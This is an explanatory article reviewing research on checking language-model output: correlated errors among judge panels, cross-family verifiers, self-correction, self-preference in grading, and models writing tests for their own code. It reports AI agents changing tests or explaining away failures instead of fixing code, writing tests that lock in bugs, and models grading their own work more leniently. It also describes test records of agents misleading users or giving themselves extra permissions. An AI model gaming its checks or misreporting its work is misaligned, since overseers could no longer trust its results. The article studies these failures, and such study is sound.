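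Kohli converts the correlation between the judges' errors into a number of *effective votes*. Suppose n judges make errors with the same variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The variance of their average error is then σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. For independent judges, it would be σ²/n. The number of independent judges whose average would be equally noisy is therefore

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

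The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391, so the panel of nine was equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. Five judges with the same correlation would be equivalent to 1.95. Adding more such judges could never raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6, because averaging does not remove the errors they all share.

The majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Kohli estimates that nine judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94% if they had voted independently. On two similar datasets, the panel scored 6.5 and 2.5 points below its best judge. But a team without labelled data would not know which judge was best, so a panel can still protect it from choosing a bad one.

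Unanimity was also weaker evidence of a correct answer than it looks. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 items, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong, compared with about 0.02% if the judges had been independent. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but they all chose the same wrong answer on only 29 of these, so their disagreement exposed the other 22 failures.

Ambiguous sentences can't explain most of the effect. Some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings, since a judge counts as wrong whenever it departs from the human majority. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes. On a different task, choosing the better of two responses, it was worth 1.99. Asking the judges to reason step by step before answering made their errors more alike and reduced the panel's worth from 2.18 votes to 1.94.

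Choosing judges from different developers helped little. Pairs from the same developer had a correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different developers. The three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different developers, with the highest correlation, 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each developer, the remaining seven were equivalent to 1.93 independent votes. By the same formula, ten people drawn from the human crowd were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8, though this comparison favours people because the same crowd determined the right answers.

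### Does a verifier from another family help?

The judges in Kohli's experiment assessed fixed items, but a verifier usually assesses what a particular producer has written. Lu and colleagues studied this with 37 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) on nine benchmarks. Each verifier saw a problem and a proposed answer, reasoned about them, and then accepted or rejected the answer. Verifier gain was smallest when models checked their own answers, somewhat larger when they checked answers from other models in the same family, and largest when they checked answers from other families.

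Models that were better at solving problems accepted a larger share of their own wrong answers and of those from their model family, but a slightly smaller share of those from other families. One explanation is that strong models already check their work as they write, so another check by the same model catches few additional errors. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the solutions from Qwen3 models and 73% of those from DeepSeek models, but in 1% to 2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

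Similarity between the verifier and the model it checks also seems to matter in itself. Lu and colleagues found that verifiers accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' free-text answers, and every judge gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to its own, even after controlling for the judged models' accuracy. In one case, a large Qwen model rated a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a large Llama model as 67% correct, although the Llama model was 10 percentage points more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions.

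Gorbett and colleagues got much less encouraging results with 15 open-weight models. With one of their two kinds of probe, the correlation was lower between families (0.26) than within them (0.36), but changing families reduced false agreement only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With the other kind, false agreement was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%).

The lower correlation only slightly reduced how often two checkers accepted the same false claim. Two of the five families had only one model each, and these models were less accurate than average, so Gorbett and colleagues repeated the comparison without them. The correlation then fell from 0.364 to 0.295. Each checker accepted about 21% of false claims, so the formula multiplies that fall of 0.069 by 0.21 × 0.79, which gives a reduction of about 1.1 percentage points. The overlap expected by chance, about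 5% of false claims, did not shrink.

The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the conflict.

| | Lu and colleagues | Gorbett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the checkers judged | Answers written by a producer model | Fixed claims from existing datasets |
| How they reached a verdict | Step-by-step reasoning | Probe readings, with no reasoning beforehand |
| Tasks | Puzzles, mathematics and knowledge questions | Facts, misconceptions, reading comprehension and film reviews |
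| Main measure | Verifier gain | Share of false claims that both accept |
| Effect of another family | Largest gain | Lower correlation, little change in false agreement |

The most important difference is probably the source of the errors. A fixed set of false claims includes many that neither checker would accept, whereas a producer's wrong answers are ones the producer itself accepted. A verifier with the same tendencies is therefore more likely to accept them too. Gorbett and colleagues did not test checkers on a producer's answers.

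Dividing their averages gives a rough estimate of how often a second checker repeats the first one's mistakes. If the first has accepted a false claim, a checker from the same family also accepts it about 47% of the time, and one from another family about 42% of the time. A fully independent checker would accept it 21% of the time, and an exact copy always would. On these claims, most of the benefit came from using a different model, even one from the same family, and switching families added little. This agrees with the poor results for self-checking in Lu and colleagues' experiment, though not with the further gain they found from switching families.

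Part of that further gain may be due to differences in the models' accuracy. The Qwen3 and DeepSeek models were among the best solvers, so when they checked other families, they were often checking weaker producers. A verifier adds more to a weak producer, whose mistakes are probably easier to spot. Lu and colleagues averaged over producers without controlling for their accuracy. They also counted Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 as separate families, although one company makes both, so their results don't show that the verifier has to come from another developer.

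The two studies also used different tasks. Lu and colleagues found the largest gains on mathematics and on puzzles such as Sudoku, where checking an answer is easier than finding it. Gains were smaller on questions of fact, where a verifier needs much the same knowledge as the producer. Many of the claims in Gorbett and colleagues' study are closer to questions of fact. The refund rule is also closer to a question of fact, because a model cannot calculate what the shop means by "delivery".

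The evidence supports using a different model over a second pass by the same one, at least for problems with checkable reasoning. Support for choosing the verifier by its developer is much weaker. In Sion and April's small test-writing experiment, tests from another developer's model did no better than the producer's own. In Gorbett and colleagues' study, false agreement between individual pairs of models ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a team could gain far more by measuring particular pairs on its own tasks than by following a rule about model families.

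Most of these measurements also come from models much less capable than those of late 2026. Goel and colleagues used open-weight models from 2024, Lu and colleagues used models with at most 72 billion parameters, and Gorbett and colleagues turned off step-by-step reasoning in the models that had it. If the trend towards similar mistakes has continued, current models make fewer errors but share a larger proportion of them. The experiments don't show which effect is larger today.

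### Making the errors differ on purpose

Knight and Leveson noted that hardware designers create diversity deliberately, by working out how several components could fail together and changing the designs to prevent it. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) describes a similar attempt with language models, which translated programming tasks into formal specifications. Some pairs of translations used the same formal language, and others used two languages chosen to make the models express the task differently.

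On one set of tasks, when both translations in a pair were wrong, they had the same wrong meaning 25.2% of the time if they used the same language and 21.9% if they used different languages. On another set, the rate fell from 10.1% to 5.7%. Using a second language prevented some shared errors without changing the model. It is less likely to help with the refund rule, because a model that takes "delivery" to mean dispatch can express the same mistake accurately in both languages.

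## Can a model judge and correct its own work unaided?

The check that takes the fewest resources is to have the model that produced an answer reread it and try to improve it. If the model does this without outside information, such as test results or a reviewer's comments, it is attempting *unaided self-correction*. Researchers usually call this "intrinsic" self-correction.

In the usual loop, a model writes an answer, criticises it, and revises it in response. Some systems repeat the critique and revision until the model has no more criticisms or reaches a set number of rounds. The verifier in this loop is the same model as the producer and uses the same context and method.

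Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, separates three abilities the loop relies on: noticing an error, locating it and fixing it. For the refund code, the agent would have to notice that the code refuses some customers who asked in time, trace this to the line that reads the dispatch date, and use the arrival date instead. An agent that noticed the problem but traced it to the wrong line might extend the limit from 30 days to 35. The customer who asked on 5 April would then get a refund, but so would some customers who received their parcels quickly and asked too late.

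### Early gains and leaked answers

The best-known version of the loop is Self-Refine, which Madaan and colleagues introduced in 2023. *Beyond Output Critique* (Wan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) puts its average gain at 20% across tasks, with only modest improvements in mathematics.

Later in 2023, Huang and colleagues found that models often failed to improve their answers to reasoning problems without outside feedback. In a 2024 survey, Kamoi and colleagues argued that the literature overstated self-correction because of impractical set-ups and unfair evaluations. Critics traced some of the reported gains to experiments that had used the right answers, as Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) recount in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*

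Right answers can distort the result even if the model never sees them, if the experimenters use them to decide when the loop stops. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right on a test with four options per question. The experimenters leave those 70 answers alone and tell the model to reconsider the other 30. If it picks at random among the options it hasn't tried, it will get about 10 more right in the first round, 10 more in the second and the last 10 in the third. Its score rises from 70% to 100%, although it has not recognised any mistakes itself. In ordinary use nobody has the answer key, so the model may also change some of the 70 answers that were right.

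A fair comparison must also allow for the extra computation a model uses when it drafts, criticises and revises instead of answering once. The model could use that computation to make fresh attempts instead. Wan and colleagues cite Huang's finding that taking the most common of several separate answers can beat self-correction when both methods use the same number of attempts.

### When a second look helps

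Revision fixes some wrong answers and spoils some right ones. If a model is right with probability p, fixes a share f of its wrong answers and spoils a share s of its right ones, its accuracy changes by

(1 − p)f − ps

A model that is right 80% of the time has four right answers for every wrong one. Revision therefore makes it more accurate only if the share of wrong answers it fixes is more than four times the share of right answers it spoils.

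Stav and colleagues measured both effects in five models that had no tools or outside feedback. One task was to choose true or false for each variable in a logical formula to make the whole formula true. Finding such values is hard, but checking them is easy because the model only has to substitute them into the formula. The other tasks included difficult reasoning puzzles and multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge and reasoning. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their counts of changed answers.

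| Task | Model | Accuracy before and after | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical formulas | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% → 93.6% | 74% | 0% |
| Logical formulas | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 97.0% → 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Multiple-choice puzzles | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.0% → 34.5% | 20% | 38% |
| Multiple-choice puzzles | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 84.0% → 85.1% | 25% | 3% |
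| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.0% → 13.5% | 12% | 77% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.2% → 35.4% | 16% | 27% |

On the formulas, every model improved substantially or reached a perfect score. On the exam, Claude Haiku 4.5 abandoned 77% of its right answers, and its accuracy rose only because so few of its initial answers were right. A model that lost right answers and fixed wrong ones at the same rates would have become less accurate if its initial accuracy had been above about 14%. None of the changes in the last four rows is statistically significant, but when Stav and colleagues pooled the five models, revision produced significant gains on every benchmark.

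They also asked two other language models to rate how easy it was to check answers in each type of reasoning puzzle. The easier an answer was to check, the more revision tended to help, with a correlation of 0.65. For puzzles that rated low on both checkability and reasoning, such as recommending a film, the gains from revision were close to zero or negative. The refund rule would probably also rate low on checkability.

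The difference between tasks may also be due to the instructions. The models only reviewed their answers for the formulas, but for the puzzles and the exam they first had to write a critique, which may lead a model to find fault with a right answer. Stav and colleagues point out that they compared each revised answer with a first answer to the same question, so the difference in instructions doesn't affect the gain on any one task. But that difference makes it harder to explain why revision spoiled so many more right answers on some tasks than on others.

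They also compared revision only with a single first answer, so their results don't show whether revision beats a vote among several fresh attempts. This was also one of the main objections to the earlier work.

Some models seem to revise whenever they are invited to, as if a change were required. In Codenames, a word game in which a player gives a one-word clue to several target words, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue in about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. A team could watch for this by tracking how often a model changes its work, without knowing the right answers, since a model that changes nearly everything isn't selecting what to correct.

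### Noticing, locating and fixing

Li tested the three abilities separately on 500 multi-step school mathematics problems. The models are old, but the experiment shows that a model can be strong in one ability and weak in another.

| Model | Wrong answers | Noticed | Fixed unaided | Fixed with its own hint | Fixed within three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 57% | 17% | 27% | 20% |
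| GPT-3.5 | 168 | 82% | 27% | 15% | 68% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 10% | 29% | 13% | 61% |

Claude 3 Haiku detected only 10% of its errors but fixed 29%, so it must have fixed many of them by solving the problem again. GPT-3.5 detected 82% but fixed no more than Claude. The detection figures are less informative than they look because Li showed the models only wrong answers, so a model that called every answer wrong would score 100%.

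The hints were the model's own guesses about which step had gone wrong. Li writes that they hurt all three models, but DeepSeek-Chat fixed more errors with hints (8) than without (5). The hints roughly halved the number of fixes for the other two models. A wrong guess may make the model stick to reasoning it would otherwise have abandoned. Tyen and colleagues found that models can repair an error when told where it is but can't find it themselves. If so, outside help would be most useful for locating the error.

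Li also describes an "accuracy-correction paradox", in which the most accurate model fixes the smallest share of its errors. The proposed explanation is that strong models make few arithmetic slips, so most of their errors are misunderstandings of the problem, which are harder to correct. GPT-3.5 classified 62% of its own errors as calculation slips, compared with 22% for DeepSeek-Chat. The explanation is plausible, and the refund error is this kind of misunderstanding. But DeepSeek-Chat made only 30 errors, so its true rate of unaided fixes could be anywhere from 6% to 35%, a range that includes the other two models' rates.

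The newer data don't show a consistent paradox either. Gemini 3 Pro Preview was by far the most accurate model on the formulas and puzzles that Stav and colleagues used. It fixed all its errors on the formulas and a quarter of its errors on the multiple-choice puzzles, where only one other model fixed a larger share. But on the open-ended puzzles it fixed only about 9%, the smallest share of the five models.

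The gap between Li's models is wider after three rounds of revision, when GPT-3.5 had fixed 68% of its errors and DeepSeek-Chat 20%. These figures overstate what the models could do in practice because, as in the experiments that used an answer key, they revised only wrong answers. More rounds could therefore fix errors but could not make correct answers wrong.

In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) tested whether eight small models could write useful hints for themselves. When a model got a question wrong, the researchers gave it its own reasoning and the correct answer, and asked it to write a hint that didn't reveal the answer. The model then tried the question again with the hint. Accuracy rose by only 4.4 percentage points on average, and longer hints tended to help less because they often contained repetition or irrelevant text.

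Igitkhanian and Arakelyan argue that a model that can't correct itself when it can see the right answer is unlikely to do so without it. This is reasonable for models of this size, although writing a useful hint is a somewhat different skill from repairing an answer. The hints may have contributed even less than 4.4 points. The models retried only the questions they had got wrong, so their accuracy could not fall, and some of the gain may have come from the second try.

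### The same error in someone else's message

A model may miss an error in its own work because it can't recognise the error or because it doesn't question its own earlier statements. In 2025, Tsui coined the term *self-correction blind spot* for cases where models correct errors in outside text but miss the same errors in their own. Tsui attributed this to a shortage of self-correction examples in the training data, and found that adding the word "Wait" could prompt models to correct themselves.

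*The Self-Correction Illusion* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the blind spot depends on who appears to have made a false statement. Chat systems label each piece of text with a role, such as the user's message, a tool's result or the model's own reasoning. The experiment kept the text of the false statement identical and changed only its role.

Chen and colleagues had a model solve a problem, then inserted a false step, such as "5 × 16 = 96", into its private reasoning and let it continue. For each pairing of model and task, they kept 30 problems on which the model had not flagged the false step. They then told the model to audit its reasoning and identify any wrong intermediate result. In the comparison conditions, a copy of the false statement also appeared as a message from the user, a result from a calculator or a note in the system's memory.

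Llama-3.3-70B never identified the false step in the arithmetic problems without the copy, but did so 87% of the time when the copy was in a memory note. When the copy came from the user, the rate rose from 40% to 90% for GPT-4o and from 53% to 93% for Claude Sonnet 4. At least one of the outside roles produced a significant increase in 10 of the 12 pairings, and the largest increase in each of those 10 ranged from 23 to 93 percentage points. Starting the user's copy with "Wait" added little, since a plain copy did at least as well in 10 of the 12 pairings.

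The copy might raise the rate by showing the model where to look. To test this, Chen and colleagues repeated the statement within the model's own reasoning, which raised the rate by only about 7 points. For Qwen2.5-72B, marking off the copy with brackets or a neutral tag raised the rate from 17% to between 33% and 40%, while a memory note raised it to 70%. Drawing attention to the statement explains part of the effect, but the role adds a good deal more. General warnings that earlier reasoning might contain errors produced rates of only 0% to 23%.

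These percentages measure how often the models said the statement was wrong. The accuracy of their final answers hardly changed. The models often recalculated the right value without mentioning the false one. That may be enough for a team that only needs working code, but it doesn't help a reviewer who reads the agent's reasoning to find out what went wrong.

Another of their results is hard to reconcile with this silent recalculation. On problems that Qwen2.5-72B had originally solved correctly, it adopted a planted claim from its own reasoning 83% of the time, but an identical claim from outside at most 3% of the time. Simply telling it to treat the memory note as true and not to verify it raised the rate for outside claims to 70%.

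The experiment supports a simple precaution: giving a model its draft back as somebody else's document instead of asking it to reconsider what it has just written. A fresh conversation does this automatically. But the planted errors were ones the model could recognise, such as 5 × 16 = 96, which a model that can multiply can detect. The precaution would help less if the model had itself misread "delivery".

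### Models that check as they write

Many newer models reason at length before they answer, and often check and correct themselves as they do. Developers have trained this behaviour with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever leads a model to good results. The behaviour seems to reduce the blind spot in some models. DeepSeek-R1, an early model of this kind, identified the planted error in all 57 of Chen and colleagues' trials, whichever role it appeared in. But Qwen3-30B, another reasoning model, identified only 53% of the errors planted in its own reasoning.

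A separate round of criticism then adds less, and it can make answers worse. Wan and colleagues applied one round of Self-Refine to four models on five sets of problems. Average accuracy fell from 69% to 61% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 73% to 70% for o3-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI. It rose from 34% to 36% for GPT-4o, which answers without long reasoning, but fell from 30% to 25% for the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

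DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell most on the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. It solved 85% of these puzzles before the critique and 52% afterwards, because it changed 45% of its right answers to wrong ones and fixed only a third of its wrong answers. A solution takes seconds to check, so the puzzle should be ideal for self-correction if ease of checking matters most. A plain instruction to revise also lowered accuracy, to 64%, so the critique was not the only cause of the fall.

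This conflicts with the large gains that Stav and colleagues found on logical formulas. The wording of the instructions may explain some of the difference, and some of the drops may not be reasoning failures. With another method, in which the model writes a checklist for its own answer, o3-mini's score on the Game of 24 fell from 87% to exactly 0%, which looks more like a problem with answer format than a loss of arithmetic ability.

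Wan and colleagues propose that the model restate the task instead of criticising its answer. The model lists the quantities, rules and constraints in the problem, then uses that list to write a new solution. Average accuracy rose from 69% to 72% for DeepSeek-R1, from 73% to 78% for o3-mini and from 34% to 51% for GPT-4o. Some of these gains rest on very few problems, since two of the five test sets are mathematics competitions with 30 problems each, where a single answer is worth 3.3 points. The idea is still sensible, because restating the task gives the model a chance to reread it, whereas a critique keeps its attention on the draft. For example, an agent that had to list the facts a refund rule depends on would at least have to write down a start date.

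Gemini 3 Pro Preview's results suggest that strong models can revise their answers without doing much damage. It changed only 3% of its right answers to wrong ones on the multiple-choice puzzles and fewer than 1% on the open-ended ones, but its accuracy rose by only one or two percentage points. Even this model is about a year old and well behind the best of late 2026, which may be better at judging when to leave an answer alone.

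### Does a model favour its own work?

A model can also be too lenient when it scores its own work instead of correcting it. *Self-preference* is a model's tendency to rate its own output above that of others. This preference may be fair, because the model's output may be better. Suppose a model prefers its own summaries to a rival's in 70% of pairs. If careful human readers prefer the model's summaries in 65% of pairs, at most a small part of its preference is favouritism. If they prefer them in only 50%, the model is strongly biased.

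Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that language models could often tell their own summaries from those of other models or people. When they trained models to do this better, the models that recognised their own summaries most reliably also favoured them most. This suggests that recognition contributes to the preference, since training a judge to recognise a summary doesn't improve the summary.

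Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models in which Jinming Yang and colleagues found that greater capability did not reduce models' preference for their own output and could make it worse.

Questions with known answers can help separate favouritism from merit. When a model accepts its own wrong answer, the quality of the answer can't be the reason. Lu and colleagues found that checking was least useful when models checked their own answers. But this doesn't prove favouritism, because a model may accept the same mistake whoever made it. An experimenter can test for favouritism by keeping the work the same and changing only the name of its author.

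The AI developer Anthropic runs a test of this kind on its Claude models because it uses them to review records of other Claude models' behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published with the model in April, describes the method. A weaker model carries out tasks as an agent and sometimes does something unacceptable, such as misleading the user or giving itself extra permissions. The model under test then scores how safe the behaviour was. Its instructions attribute the record sometimes to Claude and sometimes to another company's model. The difference between the two scores measures self-preference.

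Claude Haiku 4.5 was more lenient when it believed the record came from Claude, especially if the instructions reminded it that it was Claude. For Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, the difference was less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. For an earlier version of Mythos Preview, it was less than 0.1 points and not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 was the first model since Opus 4.7 to show a clear bias of this kind. The bias was detectable but small, again only about 0.1 points. If a reviewer flagged every record that scored below 5, a shift of 0.1 would change the decision only for records scoring very close to 5.

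This effect is far smaller than the one Chen and colleagues found, even though both experiments keep the text the same and change its apparent source, but they use different measures, so the sizes aren't directly comparable. In Anthropic's test, the model always receives the record as outside material to review, whether or not the label says Claude. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the false statement moves from the model's own reasoning into someone else's message. A model may therefore be fairly even-handed about finished work that carries its name and still fail to question what it has just written.

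Anthropic used records from a model it did not test, so that no grader would recognise its own work. This isolates the effect of the label but leaves out any preference for a familiar style. It also can't reveal a shared blind spot, because a grader that doesn't penalise a certain kind of misconduct will give the same high score under both labels, so its measured self-preference will be zero.

*Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026) found a similar difference between loyalty and shared standards in models trained to have different characters. A judge's character changed the scores it gave to identical stories, but judges only slightly favoured stories from models that shared their character or model family.

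## What happens when one model writes both the code and the tests?

A coding agent usually writes its code first and then its tests in the same conversation. Everything a language model writes depends on the text already in the conversation, so a mistake in the code can influence what the model decides a test should expect. Writing the tests in a new conversation prevents this, although the model may still misread the specification in the same way twice.

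### How a fault passes from code into tests

A bug in the open-source Java library Commons Lang shows how an error in code can pass into its tests. The library has a function that is meant to check whether two pieces of text are equal, even if Java stores them in different kinds of object, such as a String and a StringBuilder. The buggy version returned "not equal" when a String and a StringBuilder both contained "abc". Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, gave a model this version and asked for tests. The model wrote a test that compared a String with a StringBuilder and expected "not equal". It had found the input that triggers the bug, but it took the expected result from the buggy code.

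Zhao and colleagues repeated this with 11 models and 318 functions from 17 Java projects. They ran every test on both a buggy and a fixed version of the function. When the models worked from the buggy version, 3.84% of their tests asserted the bug, passing on the buggy version and failing on the fixed one. Only 2.98% exposed the bug, failing on the buggy version and passing on the fixed one. When the models worked from the fixed version, 0.46% of their tests asserted the bug and 8.51% exposed it. The percentages are small because a bug usually affects few inputs, so most tests give the same result on both versions.

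Models that reason at length before answering asserted the buggy behavior in 4.61% of their tests, compared with 2.94% for the other models. Models that exposed more bugs when given the correct code also tended to assert more bugs when given the buggy code, with a correlation of 0.72 between the two shares. One explanation is that a capable model reads code accurately, including its faults.

*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) studied models that test their own faulty code. Five models each wrote ten solutions to every problem in three collections of Python problems. The experimenters kept solutions that ran but gave some wrong outputs, unless they failed more than half of the reference tests. If several remained for a problem, the experimenters chose the one whose fault was hardest to detect. The same model then wrote tests, either continuing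 a conversation in which the faulty code appeared as its own earlier answer or starting a new conversation with only the task description. A test caught the fault if it failed on the faulty code and passed on a correct solution.

Tests written after the code caught about 14% of the faults, while tests written independently caught 25%. All five models did 8 to 18 percentage points better in a new conversation.

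Both rates are low, partly because the experimenters selected faults that are hard to detect. If a model wrote correct code 80% of the time and the tests never rejected correct code, then at these rates a pass would raise the probability that the code is correct to about 82% with the dependent tests and 84% with the independent ones. Tests written in a fresh context caught many more faults, but still missed three-quarters of them. The experiment doesn't show how many of these the model missed because it misread the task twice, and how many because it never tested the right input.

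Konstantinou and colleagues checked several other explanations for the gap:

- **Number of tests.** With a method that has the model question and correct its first draft, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests, compared with 4,374 from the description alone. The larger set caught fewer faults.
- **Coverage.** The tests ran more than 90% of the program's lines in nearly every condition, and higher coverage did not go with better detection.
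- **Choice of inputs.** Tests written from the description alone often used fewer inputs on which the faulty and correct programs differ. They still caught more faults, which suggests that their oracles were better.

Showing the model the description alongside the code barely helped. Tests written from both caught only about 2 points more faults than tests written from the code alone, and 13 points fewer than tests written from the description alone. The models seem to have relied mainly on the code when they could see it. Asking them to reason step by step, verify their draft or summarise the code first did not help either. On one of the three collections, even deliberately vague descriptions worked 11 to 14 points better than showing the code.

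### When a test keeps a bug in place

Developers use regression tests to record what a program does now, so that they notice if a later change breaks it. Tools that generate these tests usually keep a test only if it passes on the current code. A test that exposes a bug fails, so the tool either discards it or revises it until it passes. In the Java example, if a model correctly wrote "equal" as the expected result, its test would fail, and the model might change "equal" to "not equal".

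*On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* measured how often model-written tests enforce faults in the code they test, using 145 past changes to three Python libraries, SciPy, Qiskit and pandas. The experimenters planted small faults in the changed code and kept only those that the project's own tests missed and at least one model-written test could detect. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote tests for the faulty code and had up to six turns to revise each test until it passed and covered the changed lines. Depending on the library, 8% to 17% of the tests expected the faulty behavior, and 2.4% to 4.8% revealed the fault. In SciPy, for example, one fault reversed a check for a missing setting, so the function raised an error in its default use, and the generated test expected that error.

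The experimenters kept tests that were still failing after the last turn, which is the only reason the data include tests that revealed a fault. An ordinary tool would have discarded those tests and kept the ones that enforced a fault.

The experimenters then followed the fault-enforcing tests through later changes to each library, over a median of four to nine months. At the end, 83% to 91% of them were still relevant and still passed on the faulty code. Nearly all the others were no longer relevant because developers had rewritten the lines that contained the fault. Only 7 of the 2,480 tests came to detect their fault. When someone fixes such a bug, the test fails, and the developer has to work out whether the test or the fix is wrong.

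The tests unsurprisingly persisted, since code that nobody changes keeps giving the same results. The more worrying finding is that other checks rarely caught the faults. Tests written by the libraries' developers later failed because of the fault in 36% of cases in SciPy, but only 6% in Qiskit and 8% in pandas. However, the faults were chosen because the developers' tests had missed them. They were also artificial, and the experiment used one small model and assumed that nobody read the tests before accepting them.

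### Tests that confirm without challenging

Some self-written tests pass on wrong code because they are too weak to expose its errors. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) studied this problem in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*. Six models worked as agents on 17 programming tasks in finite element analysis, in which engineers divide a structure into small pieces and calculate how it deforms. The agents could run and revise their code before submitting it. Hamdi and colleagues examined all 249 completed submissions that failed an independent evaluation. Three language models classified the problems with each agent's checking, allowing several per submission, and a fourth settled disagreements.

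| Problem with the agent's checking | Share of 249 failed submissions |
|---|---|
| Tests covered too few situations | 73.1% |
| Tests checked only general properties | 70.3% |
| Code and check shared an error or an unchecked assumption | 28.5% |
| Agent changed a test, or explained away its result, instead of correcting the code | 12.0% |
| Agent changed the code after its last test | 6.0% |
| Tests were too lenient to detect an error | 4.4% |

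The 71 submissions that make up the 28.5% include one in which the model Kimi K3 misinterpreted a property of the material. It used the same misinterpretation in its program and in its tests' expected results, so the tests passed, but the program failed four of the five independent checks. The refund code had the same kind of error.

The two most common problems can occur even when the model understands the task correctly. GPT-5.6 Sol tested a program for vibrating structures only on a cube lined up with the axes, and the program failed on a distorted shape. GLM-5.2 treated general properties, such as the symmetry of a matrix, as proof that its formulas were right, although wrong formulas can have these properties too. A verifier that understands the task correctly could also miss errors in these ways.

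The percentages are approximate because the three judges agreed completely on only 104 of the 249 cases. The percentages also cover only failures, so they show how self-checks went wrong but don't measure how often that happened.

Weak self-tests can also hide the opposite mistake, a check that is too strict. In *VerifierBench*, agents had to write programs that judge other agents' solutions, and these programs rejected many valid ones. In a task based on the web framework Django, one program rejected valid solutions that edited a certain kind of file, although the task allowed such edits. The agent had tested the program on an incorrect solution and on its own correct one, which edited a different file. The program judged both correctly, so the agent saw no problem.

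*VerifierBench* calls this confirmatory self-testing. To expose the mistake, the agent needed to test a correct solution that differed from the one it had in mind. More correct solutions like the first would also have edited a permitted file, and the program should reject incorrect solutions anyway. Of 16 over-strict programs selected for close study, eight had passed self-tests of this kind. In the other eight cases, the agent submitted the program without seeing it accept a correct solution. In one banking task, the agent left a harmless query off a list of permitted actions, and its program rejected all nine valid solutions. The researchers chose these cases to explain known failures, so the cases don't show how common the pattern is.

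Writing many more tests of the same kind has a limit that Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, express as a formula. Suppose each test catches a given error with average probability p, and the tests' successes have an average correlation of ρ. As with Kohli's panel of judges, any number of such tests is worth at most 1/ρ independent ones, so the chance of catching the error cannot rise above about

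1 − (1 − p)^(1/ρ)

If each test has a 20% chance of catching the error and the correlation is 0.1, the limit is about 89%, the same as for ten independent tests. If the correlation is 0.2, the limit is about 67%. The formula is an approximation, but in Ma and colleagues' experiments the detection rate leveled off below 100% as they added tests.

In that experiment, a known correct program supplied the expected results for the models' tests, but the tests still missed errors because their inputs were poorly chosen. When models also wrote the expected results, their solutions passed those tests far more easily than the official tests.

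### Sion and April's experiment

The experiments above mostly examine code that is already wrong. Sion and April instead studied a producer whose code turned out to be right, so they could measure how much correct behaviour its tests left unchecked. They fixed their models, methods and two main hypotheses in advance.

They used three small web services, each with ten written requirements. They wrote the first, which handles documents and payments, and planted 14 faults in it. Two models that took no other part in the experiment wrote the others, a room-booking service with 17 faults and an equipment-loan service with 15. Each fault was a single edit to a correct version of the service. The edited service had to pass a small set of tests that the producer could see and fail a larger, hidden set.

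The producer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, received the specification and the visible tests, then wrote the service and a set of tests for it. Sion and April compared the producer's tests with those from four verifiers, each in a fresh context. They ran the experiment 15 times, five on each of three services.

| Who wrote the tests | What the writer saw | Planted faults caught | Tests with wrong oracles | Correct programs blocked, of 15 | Extra tokens per run |
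|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Producer | Specification, visible tests, own code | 85.1% | 0.6% | 0 | none |
| Same model, fresh context | Specification | 90.6% | 1.9% | 6 | 67,000 |
| Same model, fresh context | Specification and code | 93.7% | 1.0% | 6 | 76,000 |
| Same model, fresh context | Specification first, then code | 95.4% | 0.7% | 8 | 126,000 |
| GPT-5.5, fresh context | Specification first, then code | 85.1% | 2.3% | 0 | 70,000 |

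The first hypothesis was that the same-model verifier that saw the specification and then the code would catch more faults than the producer's tests. The verifier did better on 11 faults, worse on one, and the same on the other 34. A difference this large would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.006), but it is based on only the 12 faults where the results differed. On the loan service, the producer's tests and all the same-model verifiers caught the same 14 of 15 faults in every run.

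The producer's tests for the payment service left out an important requirement. If a customer's payment request times out and the customer tries again, the service must not charge twice, so it attaches a key to each payment and uses the key to recognise repeated requests. Under the specification, the key belongs to the user. The producer's code did this correctly, but its tests never checked it. One planted fault tied the key to the login session instead, so a customer who logged in again before retrying could have paid twice. In ten opportunities, the producer's tests never caught this fault or a similar one, while the verifier caught them six times.

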